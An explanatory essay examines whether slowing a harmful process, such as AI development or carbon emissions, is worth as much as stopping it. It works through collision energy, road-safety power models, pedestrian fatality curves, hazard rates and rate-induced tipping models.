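# Slowing a Harmful Process or Stopping It: The Momentum Analogy in Risk Reduction

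## The argument and three ways to read it

The momentum analogy is an argument for slowing a harmful process even when nobody can stop it. It compares the process to a car heading for a wall. If the driver sees the wall too late to stop but brakes from 100 kilometres an hour to 50, the car hits it with a quarter of the energy it had at full speed. Similarly, slowing a dangerous trend might remove most of its harm even if the trend continues.

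The argument could apply to a warming climate, an economic upheaval or the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where it bears on a practical decision. Companies are making AI systems more capable very quickly, and some researchers fear that people will lose control of them. Those who share the fear disagree about the remedy. Some want to slow development. One such plan, which Axios described in *First look* (2026), would spread it over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Others want to stop development. Whether the car analogy gives a reason to prefer slowing to stopping depends on what the argument claims.

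### Premises and conclusion

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The harm that a process does grows with the speed at which it meets its obstacle.
2. People can cut that speed before the process gets there.
3. So cutting the speed is worthwhile, even if the process never stops.

A driver loses almost nothing by braking, but slowing an industry or a technology means going without some of its benefits for a while. The conclusion that slowing them is worthwhile therefore needs another premise, that the harm avoided is greater than the loss from slowing down.

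Neither premise requires the wall to be unavoidable. In the story it is unavoidable, so the driver can choose only how hard to hit it. A driver with enough road left could also stop before the wall, and the story gives no reason not to.

### Three claims

It is easy to take the car as support for any of three claims:

- (A) Slowing helps even without stopping.
- (B) The same cut in speed is worth more at a high speed than at a low one, so slowing a fast process can be worth more than ending a slow one.
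- (C) Slowing a process is worth more than stopping that same process.

D(v) is the harm done by a process that meets its obstacle at speed v. Claim A requires only that D(v) rises with v. Slowing the process then removes some harm, whether the rise is steep or shallow.

Claim B needs harm to be convex in speed, which means that each further unit of speed adds more harm than the unit before it. Taleb, an essayist and former trader, gives two examples in the chapter *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012). Seven bottles of wine in one evening do more damage than a bottle a night for a week, and he reckons that one crash into a wall at fifty miles an hour harms a car more than ten crashes at five. Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady state the point formally in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), where multiplying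 the stress by n multiplies the harm by more than n.

If energy represents harm, the braking car fits claim B. Slowing from 100 to 50 removes three quarters of the car's energy, and stopping from 50 would remove the remaining quarter. Slowing the fast car therefore prevents three times as much harm as stopping an identical car that was going 50. If harm were proportional to speed, both would prevent the same amount.

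The comparison has to be between equal cuts in speed. Even without convexity, when harm is proportional to speed, taking 50 off a fast car prevents more harm than taking 20 off a slow one because the cut is larger. The two processes must also share one harm curve. A loaded lorry at 50 carries far more energy than a small car at 100, so halting the lorry would prevent more damage than slowing the car. Claim B therefore doesn't justify always targeting the fastest process. Applying it requires showing that the fast and slow processes do comparable damage at comparable speeds.

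The collision does not support Claim C. A driver who stops short of the wall avoids all the harm that braking to 50 would have avoided, and the remaining quarter too. Whatever the shape of the curve, as long as harm never rises when speed falls, D(0) is no larger than D(50), so stopping removes at least as much harm as slowing. At best, slowing removes the same amount, which happens when the reduced speed is below a threshold under which no harm occurs. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) illustrates such a threshold with a coffee cup on a table, which survives countless small earthquakes unharmed but is permanently broken by one large one.

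It is easy to slip from B to C. "Slowing can be worth more than stopping" is true when it compares slowing a fast process with stopping a slow one. Without the mention of two processes, the sentence becomes claim C, which is false of the car. A similar mistake is to leave out the last cut in speed because the first removes the most harm. That is a good reason to make the first cut early, but the last one still removes a quarter of the car's original energy.

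### When slowing could still beat stopping

Claim C can still hold for reasons the harm curve doesn't capture. Stopping may cost more than slowing, be less likely to succeed, or cause harm of its own.

Suppose that braking to 50 is certain to work, while an attempt to stop either stops the car or leaves it at 100. If energy again stands in for harm and the two options cost the same, attempting to stop is better only if it succeeds more than three times in four. That threshold is lower if a failed attempt still takes off some speed, or if the milder braking might not work.

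Stopping can itself cause harm. Brookings' *Stopping Distance*, an essay on climate policy, points out that a driver who brakes too hard skids and takes longer to stop. The forum post *safe stasis fallacy*, which takes up an argument by Lewis Anslow, gives an example from energy policy. Campaigners against nuclear power did not set out to promote coal, but growing economies needed electricity, so utilities burned more coal where the campaigners held nuclear power back.

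The coal example supports claim C less than it appears to, because building nuclear plants slowly would also have meant more coal than building them fast, though less than building none. Slowing a process usually causes some of the same harm as stopping it. Slowing is better only if going from slow to stopped would cause more harm than it prevents. The skid example fits this condition, since gentle braking causes no skid.

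### Earlier statements

Claim A is much older than worries about AI. *The Great Transformation*, by the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944), made it about the English enclosures, in which landlords fenced off open fields and commons and turned ploughland into sheep pasture, driving out the people who had lived off the land. The Crown fought the enclosures from the 1490s to the 1640s and lost. Nineteenth-century historians took this defeat as proof that its laws against enclosure had been useless. Polanyi answered that the purpose of the laws may have been to slow the change, which they did: "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction." A slower pace gave displaced families a chance to find other work, such as in the growing wool trade, before the loss of their land ruined them.

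The historical claim is open to doubt, because Polanyi also reports that landlords easily evaded the laws by packing juries with their own servants or ploughing a single furrow across a pasture, and he doesn't estimate how much the laws slowed enclosure. The logical point still holds that an effort can affect a change without stopping it. Scholars of international political economy have seldom taken up the idea, according to *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State*, a blog post from CIPS, a Canadian centre for policy studies.

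The wall appears in writing on climate. Evan (2017), in *Speed Kills*, a short explainer on rising carbon dioxide, compared how abruptly a car can go from 60 miles an hour to zero. Over thirty seconds no drink spills, but over three hundredths of a second the car has in effect hit a brick wall. Evan and jg (2022), in *Speed Kills*, instead described a driver who looks up to find a wall across the road, cannot avoid hitting it, and can only try to limit the damage. This is the momentum analogy, though they do not call it that. They say that slower emissions give us more time, but that the only real solution is to bring net emissions to zero.

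The version for AI has no identifiable author. Writers on AI use cars to make other points. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, an entry in a research group's wiki on how AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, notes that a car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts. Perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to use them. The concern there is the time to respond, not the energy of the impact. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also uses a car, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, but the obstacle is a cliff: "This car is careening toward a cliff. Stop."

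### Rate, level and hazard

Applying the argument to anything other than a car requires a few more terms. The rate, or speed, of a process is how much it advances per unit of time, like the litres per minute running into a bath. Its level is how far it has advanced at a given moment, like the depth of the water. Turning the tap down lowers the rate, but the level keeps rising. Slowing a process means lowering its rate but not to zero, and stopping it means bringing the rate to zero.

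Two looser uses of "slowing" cause confusion. One counts a drop in acceleration as slowing. In a parable from the Oxford Martin School, someone wakes at the helm of a supertanker bound for cliffs and, after frantic efforts, may have reduced its acceleration. The ship is still gaining speed, so strictly it has not slowed. The other use is common in the AI debate. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts as "slowing" both a general drop in the speed of progress and a halt to whole categories of work until people can be confident that it is safe. Some forms of slowing are then forms of stopping, which makes it hard to ask which is better.

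In the story of the wall, the crash is certain and only its severity is uncertain. With many other dangers, the disaster would be total, but it might not happen. Speed affects these dangers through the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler might have a hazard rate of 0.01 a year. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over time, so a household that keeps the boiler for twelve years runs a cumulative hazard of 0.12.

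That total is the cumulative hazard, H, which still has to be converted into a probability. The chance of getting through the whole period safely is e^(−H), as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets out for AI, so the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). For the boiler, 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because a boiler that bursts in the third year cannot burst again in the ninth. The gap between H and P widens as H grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the risk from AI development, has a scenario with a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent.

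Moving more slowly can raise or lower the cumulative hazard. Someone who crosses a frozen pond slowly may strain the ice less with each step but also spends longer standing on it. The car example has no such trade-off, because all the danger comes at the moment of impact.

### What decides whether the argument transfers

Claim B depends on harm being convex in speed, and convexity for one kind of harm is no evidence of convexity for another. Taleb notes that even convex harm curves upward only to a certain level. A fall from thirty feet is about enough to kill, so a fall from sixty can hardly do more. Beyond that level, extra speed adds no harm and a modest cut in speed removes none. The choice of obstacle therefore matters. A car that goes over a cliff at 50 is as lost as one that goes over at 100, and if AI development leads to a cliff, even claim A fails for any slowing that doesn't prevent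 the fall.

The harm may come from the pace of the process, the level it reaches, or both. A reader of *Speed Kills* (Evan, 2022), an update of the earlier explainer, objected that the total amount of carbon dioxide matters and the rate of emission does not. Evan replied that both matter, since people can cope with a sea that rises a foot in a century but would struggle with a foot in a decade. By Evan and jg's figures, if carbon dioxide had risen at a third of its actual rate since about 1800, it would have reached its 2020 concentration around 2100. Damage that depends on the concentration would only have been delayed by eighty years. Some of the damage that depends on the pace would never have happened, because living things and societies would have had much longer to adapt.

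The driver gains nothing by hitting the wall a second later; the whole benefit is the lower speed. But when a process runs for years, people can use a delay to prepare, and the extra years are worth something to those who live through them. Grace lists the objection that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later", and considers it a bad mental habit to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. That answers the objection but does not show how much a delay is worth. Evan and jg see some benefit in delay only if people use it to soften the impact.

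## Energy, braking and injury in a collision

A car that brakes from 100 kilometres an hour to 50 loses half of its momentum but three quarters of its kinetic energy. If the harm in a crash were proportional to momentum, braking from 50 to 0 would prevent as much harm as braking from 100 to 50, and the example would not support claim B, that a cut in speed is worth more at a high speed than at a low one. The argument therefore depends on energy, and "momentum analogy" is the wrong name for it. It also depends on injuries rising with energy, which they roughly do on real roads at moderate speeds, but not at speeds where nearly every crash is already fatal.

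### Momentum and kinetic energy

A body's momentum is its mass times its speed, mv. Its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving, is ½mv². A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second) has a momentum of about 41,700 kilogram-metres a second and a kinetic energy of about 579 kilojoules. At 50 kilometres an hour, it has half the momentum but only a quarter of the energy, about 145 kilojoules.

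The car's mass doesn't change while it brakes, so its kinetic energy at different speeds can be compared using the square of the speed alone. The square falls from 10,000 to 2,500 as the car slows from 100 to 50, and from 2,500 to zero as it stops. Slowing from 60 to 50 reduces the square by 1,100 (3,600 less 2,500), while slowing from 10 to 0 reduces it by only 100. The first cut therefore removes eleven times as much energy as the second, although both reduce the speed by 10. The energy removed is proportional to the size of the cut times the average of the starting and final speeds, which is 55 for the first cut and 5 for the second.

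Other harms may rise more steeply or less steeply with speed than energy does. If harm is proportional to v^n, where v is speed, halving the speed removes 1 − 2^(−n) of the original harm, and stopping from there removes the remaining 2^(−n).

| n | Removed by halving the speed | Removed by then stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 29% | 71% |
| 1 (momentum) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (energy) | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
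| 4 | 94% | 6% |

Claim A, that slowing helps even without stopping, holds for every n above zero. Claim B, that the first cut in speed helps most, holds only when n is above 1. When n is below 1, the last cut helps most.

Philosophers once disagreed about whether mv or mv² was the true measure of a moving body's force. In 1644 Descartes took it to be size times speed. Leibniz objected in 1686 that raising one pound by four ells (an old unit of length) takes as much work as raising four pounds by one ell, so the two weights should have equal force when they fall back to the ground. The one-pound weight falls four times as far but lands only twice as fast. Its mv is therefore 2 and the four-pound weight's is 4, while mv² is 4 for both. In the 1720s the Dutch physicist Willem 's Gravesande dropped brass balls of different weights into soft clay and found that they made equal dents when their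 mv² was equal. Physicists kept both quantities because they measure different effects of a force. The force on a body multiplied by the time it acts gives the change in momentum, and the force multiplied by the distance over which it acts gives the change in energy.

*The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019), a review for the European Transport Safety Council, argues that people are hurt in a crash because their momentum changes too fast, not because of energy. Someone could die in a collision between two almost perfectly springy cars, even though hardly any energy would be lost. If a body of mass m goes from speed v to rest in a time t, the average force on it is mv/t. But the car's front can crumple only by some fixed distance s, and a faster car covers that distance in less time. With steady deceleration, t is 2s/v, so the force is mv²/2s. If the car crumples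 by 60 centimetres, its occupants would decelerate at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour and about 66 times at 100.

The force rises with the square of the speed, as energy does, but only because the stopping distance is fixed. If a car took the same time to stop at every speed, the force would be proportional to the speed, and halving the speed would only halve the force. The square relationship therefore may not hold for other kinds of sudden change.

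### Braking and stopping distance

Hard braking applies a roughly constant force F to a car. Over a distance d, that force removes kinetic energy Fd, so a car that slows from speed v₀ to v₁ over that distance satisfies ½mv₀² − ½mv₁² = Fd. Dividing by ½m gives v₁² = v₀² − 2ad, where a is the deceleration, F/m, so each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount.

*Seventy Versus One Hundred*, by ColinTheMathmo, uses a puzzle to show how easy it is to underestimate the consequences. Two identical cars are level with each other on a straight road, one going at 70 kilometres an hour and the other at 100. Their drivers see an obstruction and brake at the same moment, and the slower car stops just in time. Stopping it reduced the square of its speed by 4,900, the square of 70. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the faster car's speed by the same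 amount, from 10,000 to 5,100. The square root of 5,100 is about 71, so the faster car has lost only 29 kilometres an hour when it hits the obstruction, and is still going faster than the slower car was before it braked.

The answer depends on the brakes removing the same energy in every metre, an assumption ColinTheMathmo revisits in *Seventy Versus One Hundred Revisited*. If the brakes instead removed the same energy in every second, a fast car would lose less energy per metre because it covers each metre in less time. The cube of the speed would then fall steadily with distance, and the faster car would hit the obstruction at about 87.

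Drivers also need time to react. Stopping distance is the reaction distance, which the car covers before the brakes act, plus the braking distance. For a reaction time t, it is vt + v²/2a, so doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance. Flying Colours Maths' *A variant on a classic* adds reaction time to the puzzle, using distances from Britain's Highway Code. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 21 metres before it starts to brake and another 75 while braking. A car at 100 miles an hour would travel 30 metres before braking, leaving 66 of the 96 metres for braking, and would hit the obstruction at about 75 miles an hour.

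A small difference in speed can decide whether a serious collision happens. The Australian Academy of Science's *The science of low-level speeding* describes a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and another overtaking it at 65 when a child on a bicycle comes out of a driveway. Both drivers take 1.5 seconds to apply the brakes fully, during which the faster car covers 27.1 metres and the slower one 25. At the point where the slower car stops, the faster one is still travelling at over 30 kilometres an hour, so driving 5 kilometres an hour slower reduces the impact speed by more than 30. The slower driver avoids the collision and so never has to choose how severe it will be. The same is true of anyone who drives slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see.

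Early braking removes more energy per second than later braking, but the same amount per metre. A car that decelerates steadily at 7 metres per second squared stops from 100 kilometres an hour in about 4 seconds and 55 metres. In the first 2 seconds it slows to 50 kilometres an hour and travels 41 metres, and in the last 2 it travels the remaining 14. The first 2 seconds remove three quarters of the car's kinetic energy, three times as much as the last 2, but they also take up three quarters of the stopping distance. A constant braking force F removes energy at a rate of Fv per second at speed v, but F per metre at any speed.

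A driver heading for a wall has limited distance in which to brake. Although energy is convex in speed, the first metre of braking helps that driver no more than the last. Claim B compares equal cuts in speed, so it can guide people's efforts only if those cuts also require about the same resources. If cutting a high speed by 10 takes eleven times the resources needed to cut a low speed by 10, the high-speed cut gives no more benefit for the resources used.

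### How often crashes happen and how bad they are

A faster car is more likely to crash because it needs more road to stop, and its crashes are worse. The driver heading for the wall can change only how bad the crash is. Evidence about total road deaths combines both effects, so it can make slowing look more valuable than it would be for that driver.

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, separates the effect of speed on the number of accidents from its effect on their severity. Nilsson, who had worked on most of Sweden's speed-limit experiments since 1967, proposed that the number of injury accidents changes with the square of the average traffic speed, and that the probability of such an accident being fatal does too. The number of fatal accidents therefore changes with the fourth power. If the average speed halved, there would be a quarter as many injury accidents,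 and the share that were fatal would also fall to a quarter, leaving one sixteenth as many fatal accidents. For a car that is certain to crash, only the change in severity counts, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the risk of death, as the energy formula would suggest.

Changes in speed limits have let researchers test the model. To save energy, Sweden lowered the limit on some roads from 110 kilometres an hour to 90 in 1979, and the average speed there fell from 105 to 94. The model predicts 20 percent fewer injury accidents and 36 percent fewer fatal ones. Injury accidents actually fell by 25 percent and fatal ones by 52 percent, although the 95 percent confidence interval for fatal accidents ran from 10 to 90 percent. Denmark lowered its urban limit from 60 to 50 in 1985, and speeds fell by 4 to 6 percent. Injuries fell by 9 percent and deaths by 24 percent, compared with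 predictions of about 10 and 20 percent. These are good results for such a simple formula, but speeds fell by far less than half in both countries.

Later work has kept the general idea but changed the exponents. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) drew on 526 estimates from 115 studies. Its exponents, listed in *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013), depend strongly on how serious the accident is. The last column below applies the power-n rule to them.

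| Kind of accident, all roads | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | Share that halving the speed would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 3.5 | 2.4 to 4.6 | 91% |
| Serious injury | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 75% |
| Slight injury | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 50% |
| Damage to property only | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% |

The shares are extrapolations, since a typical change in these studies was only about 5 kilometres an hour. Even so, claim B holds more strongly for fatal accidents than the energy formula implies. It may not hold at all for accidents with slight injuries or damaged cars, because their number falls roughly in proportion to speed, as momentum does. Whether the first cut in speed prevents more harm than the last therefore depends on which harm is being counted, even on the same roads.

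A single exponent also can't be right at every speed. Under a power law, slowing from 100 to 75 removes the same percentage of fatal accidents as slowing from 20 to 15, because both cut speed by a quarter. Elvik found this implausible, since very few accidents at 20 are fatal. When Elvik sorted the data for injury accidents by initial speed, the exponents were above 3 for speeds over 80 and mostly below 2 for speeds under 70.

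An exponential curve, on which harm is proportional to e^(βv), allows for this. For fatal accidents, Elvik estimated β at 0.069 per kilometre an hour, which means that cutting speed by 10 kilometres an hour halves the number of fatal accidents, whatever the starting speed. Halving a large number prevents more deaths than halving a small one, so claim B holds on this curve too. Compared with the power law, the exponential curve puts more of the benefit at high speeds. An increase of one kilometre an hour adds about twice as many fatal accidents on the exponential curve as on the power curve at 115 kilometres an hour, but fewer than half as many at 65.

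Both curves fit Elvik's grouped data extremely well, partly because grouping removes much of the scatter. Safer cars have not weakened the relationship. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, used only studies with data from after 2000 and found exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents, both higher than before. They suggest that better brakes and stability control may partly explain the increase. An older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55, whereas a newer one can avoid the accident at 50 but not at 55. Because there were only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury accidents, the exact exponents are less certain than the direction of the change.

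Evidence on individual drivers bears more directly on how often crashes happen. In Australia, Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars before serious crashes and compared them with the speeds of other cars passing the same places. ETSC calculates from their data that each additional km/h raised the risk of such a crash by about 16 percent on urban roads with a 60 km/h limit and by about 11 percent on rural roads. The comparison doesn't completely isolate crash frequency, because it includes only serious crashes, and higher speed makes a crash more likely to be serious. It also didn't control for other differences between faster and slower drivers.

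Other methods give very different results. One British study linked drivers' speeds, measured once, to the collisions they reported over three years, and found that collisions rose with the thirteenth power of speed. Those collisions could have happened anywhere and at any speed. ETSC complains that "there are almost as many results as there are researchers." Police records are also biased, because officers record fewer of the minor collisions, which tend to happen at low speeds. This can make the effect of speed look steeper than it is.

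### Where more speed adds no harm

Power laws and exponential curves rise without limit, but the risk of death cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve flattens as it nears that limit. Studies of pedestrians clearly show this flattening, which Taleb illustrated with falls from thirty and sixty feet. These studies include only people already hit by a car, so their results don't depend on how often collisions happen.

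A widely used curve comes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, whose investigators go to the scene of an accident and reconstruct the speed of the impact from evidence such as brake marks. The sample, which Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, describe, consisted of 490 pedestrians aged 15 or older who had been in collisions with the fronts of cars between 1999 and 2007. Thirty-six of them died. Severe accidents are more likely than mild ones to enter such a database, so Rosén and Sander weighted the cases to match national statistics. Their 2009 analysis gave the probability of death at an impact speed of v kilometres an hour as

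P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v)).

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. It gives a risk of 1.5 percent at 30 kilometres an hour, 8 percent at 50, 35 percent at 70 and 89 percent at 100. The table uses the formula to compare cuts of 20 kilometres an hour along the whole curve. Its last column shows the energy each cut removes, as a multiple of the energy removed by the cut from 20 to 0.

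| Cut in impact speed (km/h) | Risk of death before and after | Percentage points removed | Energy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 120 | 99.7% to 98% | 2 | 13 |
| 120 to 100 | 98% to 89% | 9 | 11 |
| 100 to 80 | 89% to 57% | 32 | 9 |
| 80 to 60 | 57% to 18% | 39 | 7 |
| 60 to 40 | 18% to 4% | 15 | 5 |
| 40 to 20 | 4% to 0.6% | 3 | 3 |
| 20 to 0 | 0.6% to 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 |

The same cut in speed removes the most energy from the fastest car, but it prevents the most deaths in the middle of the range, from 80 to 60. Slowing from 140 to 120 removes nearly twice as much energy as that and prevents about a twentieth as many deaths. At low speeds, there is little risk left to remove. The estimates for the highest speeds depend more on the formula than on the sample, which included few deaths, but any curve of this kind has to flatten as it approaches 100 percent.

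In the original example, slowing from 100 to 50 reduces the risk by 81 percentage points, and stopping from 50 reduces it by only 8. That ratio is about ten to one, compared with the three to one given by the energy formula. It is higher because 100 is only partway into the flat top of the risk curve, while 50 is close to the flat bottom. If the car had slowed from 160 to 110, the risk would have fallen by only 5 points.

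On an S-shaped curve, claim B is true below the midpoint and can be false above it. The midpoint of Rosén and Sander's curve, where half of the pedestrians die, is at 77 kilometres an hour. Claim A always holds, since slowing reduces the risk at least a little, but near the top of the curve the gain may be too small to be worth pursuing. Claim C, that slowing is worth more than stopping, is still false, but because the curve is nearly flat at the bottom, slowing can be worth almost as much as stopping. A car that slows from 100 to 30 kilometres an hour before it hits a pedestrian reduces the pedestrian's risk of death from 89 percent to 1.5 percent.

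The S-shape probably reflects differences between people. Each person can survive a blow up to some strength and dies from a harder one. This threshold varies with age and with where the car strikes the body. As impact speed rises, it exceeds more people's thresholds, and the curve is steepest where thresholds are most common. A single victim with an unknown threshold would give the same kind of curve, which would then show the probability that a given speed exceeds that person's threshold.

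*Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (Martin and Wu, 2018) modelled pedestrians' risk of death using data on all fatal crashes in France in 2011 and a random sample of one in twenty road injuries. The model fitted the data better when it used the square of the impact speed, which corresponds to energy. Energy therefore appears to be a good measure of the severity of the blow, although the risk of death is not proportional to it.

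### Locating the middle of the curve

A cut in speed reduces risk most in the middle of the curve, so it matters where the middle is. The studies agree on the curve's shape but not on its position. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies of deaths from six countries, covering 36,138 pedestrians, in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*. They found a risk of death of 5 percent at 30 kilometres an hour, 13 percent at 40, 29 percent at 50, 50 percent at 59 and 90 percent at 80. The risk rose fastest between 30 and 70 kilometres an hour.

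Those figures include a case in which claim B fails. Slowing a car from 120 to 80 km/h can lower the risk of death by at most 10 percentage points, because the risk at 80 is still 90 percent. Stopping a car that was going at 40 km/h lowers the risk by about 13 points. Stopping the slower car therefore prevents more harm, even though both cars slow by 40 km/h and the cars and victims may be identical.

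The estimates of 29 percent and 8 percent for the risk of death at 50 kilometres an hour differ at least partly because of how researchers chose their cases. Rosén, Stigson and Sander, in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every paper written before 2000 used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries, and so overestimated the risk. Older estimates for that speed ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Hussain and colleagues included many studies that had not corrected for this bias. They doubt that the usual weights are accurate, and point out that restricting their analysis to weighted studies only slightly changed the effect of each additional kilometre an hour. But that comparison measures only the steepness of the risk curve. Sampling too many deaths shifts the whole curve towards lower speeds even if its steepness stays the same, so the weighted estimates are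 probably closer to the truth.

Newer American data support the weighted estimates at moderate speeds but not at high ones. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes, nearly all from 2015 to 2022, and weighted them to match national figures. They estimated the risk of death at 10 percent for an impact speed of 50 km/h, 50 percent at 68 km/h and 90 percent at 86 km/h. Their estimate at 50 km/h is close to the German 8 percent and far below the pooled studies' 29 percent. But their speed for a 50 percent risk is about halfway between the other two, and their speed for a 90 percent risk is closer to the pooled studies' 80 km/h than to the German curve's 101 km/h.

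Rosén and Sander estimate that a typical error in the German database's reconstructed speeds is about 15 percent of the true speed. Random errors of this kind also flatten the curve, because they mix fast impacts with slow ones. The true curve is therefore likely to be somewhat steeper than the published one, with more of the benefit in a narrower range of speeds.

The risk of less severe injury approaches 100 percent at much lower speeds than the risk of death does. According to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of work by Monfort and Mueller, a pedestrian hit at 20 miles an hour (32 kilometres an hour) has a 1 percent chance of dying and a 46 percent chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a broken bone. At 35 miles an hour, those chances are 19 percent and 86 percent. Slowing from 35 to 20 therefore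 prevents nearly all of the deaths but only about half of the injuries. The reason to slow below 20 is mainly to prevent more injuries, since few deaths remain to be prevented.

The benefit of slowing down also depends on the vehicle. When a car of median height hits a pedestrian, the risk of a serious injury rises from 9 percent at 15 miles an hour to 52 percent at 35. For a pickup truck of median height, it rises from 11 to 91 percent. Slowing from 35 to 15 therefore reduces the risk by 43 percentage points for the car and 80 for the pickup.

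Misjudging the speed at which the risk of death saturates can make a valuable reduction in speed look pointless. According to older, biased estimates, hardly any pedestrians survived an impact above 60 kilometres an hour, so a system that braked a car from 80 to 60 before it hit someone seemed to offer little benefit. On the corrected German curve, that reduction lowers the risk of death from 57 percent to 18 percent.

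## Harm from the pace of change and harm from the amount of change

The damage in a collision depends on the car's speed at the moment of impact, but most processes that people want to slow do harm over a longer period. Carbon dioxide builds up over centuries, for example, and an epidemic spreads for months. Slowing such a process can entirely prevent harm caused by how fast conditions change, but it only postpones harm caused by how much they change, unless the final amount of change is also smaller.

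### Change that outruns a system

Imagine a ball lying in a bowl. If you slide the bowl slowly along a table, the ball moves with it, but a sharp tug over the same distance can send the ball over the rim. The bowl ends up in the same place either way, and the ball could have rested in it there.

Researchers use "tipping" for an abrupt shift of a system, such as an ecosystem or an ocean current, into a very different state. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes. Conditions can pass a level at which the system's usual state ceases to exist. A random disturbance can knock the system out of its usual state while conditions stay constant. Or conditions can change faster than the system can follow, which is called rate-induced tipping. According to *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015), a stable state exists at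 every moment in this third case, and whether the system tips depends on how fast that state moves.

Ashwin and colleagues work through an example with a single equation:

x' = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here x is the state of the system, x' is how fast that state changes, λ is an outside condition such as temperature, and μ is a positive constant. While λ stays fixed, the system can rest at x = −λ − √μ, and it returns there after a small push. A push beyond x = −λ + √μ makes x grow without limit, which represents collapse. Raising λ moves both points equally, so the distance between them is always 2√μ, and no value of λ is dangerous in itself.

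Now let λ rise steadily at rate r. Substituting y = x + λ gives the system's position relative to the moving resting place. Since y' is x' plus r, the equation becomes

y' = y² − (μ − r).

If r is less than μ, this equation has a stable resting point at y = −√(μ − r). The system keeps up with the change, trailing its old resting point by √μ − √(μ − r). If r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is always positive, so y has no resting point and the system collapses. The critical rate of change, above which the system can no longer keep up, is therefore μ. In the table, μ is 1 and the system starts at rest.

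| Rate of change, r | How far the system trails | Time until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | never |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | never |
| 1.1 | keeps growing | 9.0 |
| 2 | keeps growing | 2.4 |
| 4 | keeps growing | 1.2 |

Slowing from 4 to 2 doubles the time until collapse but does not prevent it. Slowing further to 0.9 does prevent it, and going from 0.9 to zero only brings the system closer to its resting place. Above the critical rate, Claim A, that slowing helps even without stopping, is therefore true only because slowing delays collapse. Slowing to just below that rate does as much good as stopping, so it is the better choice if it is also cheaper.

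In the example, λ rises forever, but most real changes end. *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping* (2023) shows that the critical rate is lower when the total change is larger. With μ still at 1, suppose that λ rises steadily and then stops. If it rises by no more than 2 in total, the system survives at any rate, because even a sudden jump of that size would not carry it past the point of no return. The critical rate is 2 for a total rise of 3.1 and 1.1 for a total rise of 8.8. People can therefore save a system that faces a rise of 8.8 at a rate of 2 either by slowing the change to below 1.1 or by ending it before the total rise reaches 3.1.

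### How hard the limit is to find

It is easy to claim that there is a critical rate, for example that society can absorb AI only so fast, but much harder to measure it. The system in the equation above gives little warning as it approaches its critical rate. At low speeds, it lags behind its moving resting place by about r/(2√μ), in proportion to the rate r. Assuming that this proportionality held all the way to the point of no return would give a critical rate of 4μ, four times its true value, because the pull back towards the resting place weakens as the system falls behind.

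The margin between safety and failure can also be narrow. In *Tipping mechanisms in a carbon cycle model* (2024), a simulated ocean stays stable when an outside input of carbon changes at a rate of 1.5 but tips at 1.62, so cutting the higher rate by about 7 percent prevents tipping. The purpose was to show that such tipping could happen, and the paper does not locate the exact limit. The gap is wider in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), where two interacting species keep up with a change at a rate of 0.01 but die out permanently at 0.03. Both results come from mathematical models, so they show that a system can have a critical rate, but not where it lies for a real ocean or forest.

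A system that has already been disturbed has a lower critical rate. With μ at 1, the critical rate falls from 1 to 0.75 if the system has been pushed to y = 0.5, halfway from the middle to the point of no return. At y = 0.9, it is 0.19. Systems in different conditions therefore have different critical rates, so slowing the change saves some of them and not others.

Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, modelled ten real communities of plants and pollinating animals, from South Africa to Greenland. For each community, they found 100,000 disturbed starting states from which every species would recover if conditions stayed constant. They then raised the pollinators' death rate from one value to a higher one at various speeds and counted how many starting states ended in collapse. As the speed increased, the probability of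 collapse rose steeply at first and then levelled off. They concluded that slowing the change may do little good unless the change nearly stops.

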